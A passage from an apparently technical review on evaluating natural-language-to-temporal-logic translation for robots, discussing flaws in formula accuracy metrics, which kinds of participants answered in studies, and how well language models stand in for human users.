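| Must the robot get the badge before it ever goes to the lab? | 0.81 | no, the answer is "yes" for both |
| If the robot stays out of the lab all day, should it still fetch its pass? | 0.40 | yes |

This happened in ClarifySTL's evaluation. For vague requirements, computer science students' questions scored higher on ROUGE than GPT-4o-mini's (0.545 vs. 0.486), but judges rated fewer of them as correct (71.6% vs. 86.8%). BERTScore ranked the model's questions higher, as the judges did, but only slightly (0.731 vs. 0.713).

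Scores for formulas have similar problems. Fang and colleagues' formula accuracy is the share of the reference formula's symbols that appear at the same position in the output. Suppose the intended formula is A, ¬lab U badge. Formula B, ¬lab W badge, is wrong but scores 75% because three of the four symbols match. The formula F badge ∧ (¬lab W badge) is equivalent to A but scores 0% because no symbol is in the same place. The same error lowers the score less in a longer formula. Replacing U with W in C, (¬lab U badge) ∧ F lab, gives 89%, counting brackets.

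Comparing verdicts on sample traces is closer to what matters, and Fang and colleagues do this too, but the result depends on the sample. If *lab* and *badge* are each true at random half the time, A and B disagree on only one in 1,024 traces of five moments, so B would score 99.9%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), a benchmark, supplies two traces for each formula, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. For A, the first could show a robot that gets the badge and enters the lab holding it, and the second a robot that enters without ever having had it. All four lab formulas classify both of these traces correctly.

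A formula can also be well formed but wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the system's outputs were valid LTL, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. An equivalence score can itself mislead if the test replaces the atomic propositions with placeholders. *GinSign* (2025) reports that Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, scored 95–100% that way, but only 38.8–73.6% when it also had to link each proposition to the right thing in the system.

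### Who answered in the main studies

| Who answered | Studies | What the results can show | What they can't show about non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in STL | Fang and colleagues | Whether the questions ask for the missing information | Whether someone without STL would understand them |
| Crowdworkers | Prasad and colleagues; Danas and colleagues | How often people misjudge short traces or routes | How well people answer about their own commands |
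| Simulated teachers | Roy and Huang; Mendoza and colleagues | How many questions a user who never errs would need | Misreadings, fatigue and changes of mind |
| Language models | Saha and colleagues; Ye and Yin's automatic runs | Whether a written description contains enough to answer from | Which mistakes people make |

The crowdworkers most resemble the users of a household robot. Even the computer science students in the ClarifySTL study, who had basic STL training, correctly classified only 72.0% of sentences as ambiguous or clear, so a generator shouldn't depend on users noticing ambiguities themselves.

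### Language models as stand-in users

A language model can answer thousands of questions overnight, so many developers will want to use one in place of people. Evidence from programming shows that models can answer such questions well. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) uses a model to choose among 25 candidate programs for a coding task. It groups the programs by their outputs on a few inputs, then has the model compare the groups two at a time and choose the outputs that suit the task better. It keeps the group with the most wins, and the model looks for an input on which programs in that group give different outputs. If running the programs confirms a difference, the system splits the group and repeats the process.

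OpenAI's o1-mini chose the right outputs in 87% of comparisons for programs from one code generator and 96% for programs from another. It was worse at finding inputs for which a right program and a wrong one gave different outputs, succeeding 72% and 61% of the time, respectively. The whole process took 25.7 queries on average and beat the best earlier selection method by 13 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 24.6 points without the output comparisons and by 7.7 points without the search for these inputs.

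Automata are better for finding differences between temporal formulas because they miss none. Comparing outputs carries over only partly to these formulas, because a user may accept two different robot runs, while a function has one right output for each input. The score also leaves out tasks for which no candidate is right, so it doesn't measure whether the model would detect them. The theoretical guarantees assume that answers are independent, on the grounds that separate calls to the model share no memory, but the model can misinterpret a task the same way in every call.

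A stand-in user should also make the mistakes that people make, rather than always being right. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that ask for clarification, three raters judged more than 99% of 200 simulated answers to be reliable, meaning they addressed the question and gave the intended information. This shows that the model can pass on information from its prompt. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), on clarifying software requirements, argues that such consistency isn't enough for realism and adds personalities such as a "Vague Requester" and a "Mind Changer". Models play assigned roles only approximately. When annotators for *Ask or Answer* (2026), on health misinformation, rated how well simulated users fitted their profiles, 76% of the samples scored 4 or 5, and the average was 3.87.

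*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through customer-service tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and the researchers compared the agent's success rate with its rate when a model played the customer. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. For American participants, the simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of difficulty. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than human participants.

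On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of that gap may be chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels using only five simulated runs per task, and an agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. On moderately hard tasks, the agent did worse with people, succeeding 39.0% of the time compared with 60% with simulated customers. These were whole conversations about orders and returns, so the figures don't predict the error for a single question about a robot.

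A developer can check whether a model can stand in for human participants by giving it the same stories and questions and comparing the errors question by question. If people misjudge the waiting robot 30% of the time and the model 2%, the model can't help improve that question. If the model makes more errors on the same wordings that people do, it can screen new wordings, so people need to test only the best ones. The developer has to repeat the comparison whenever they switch to another model.
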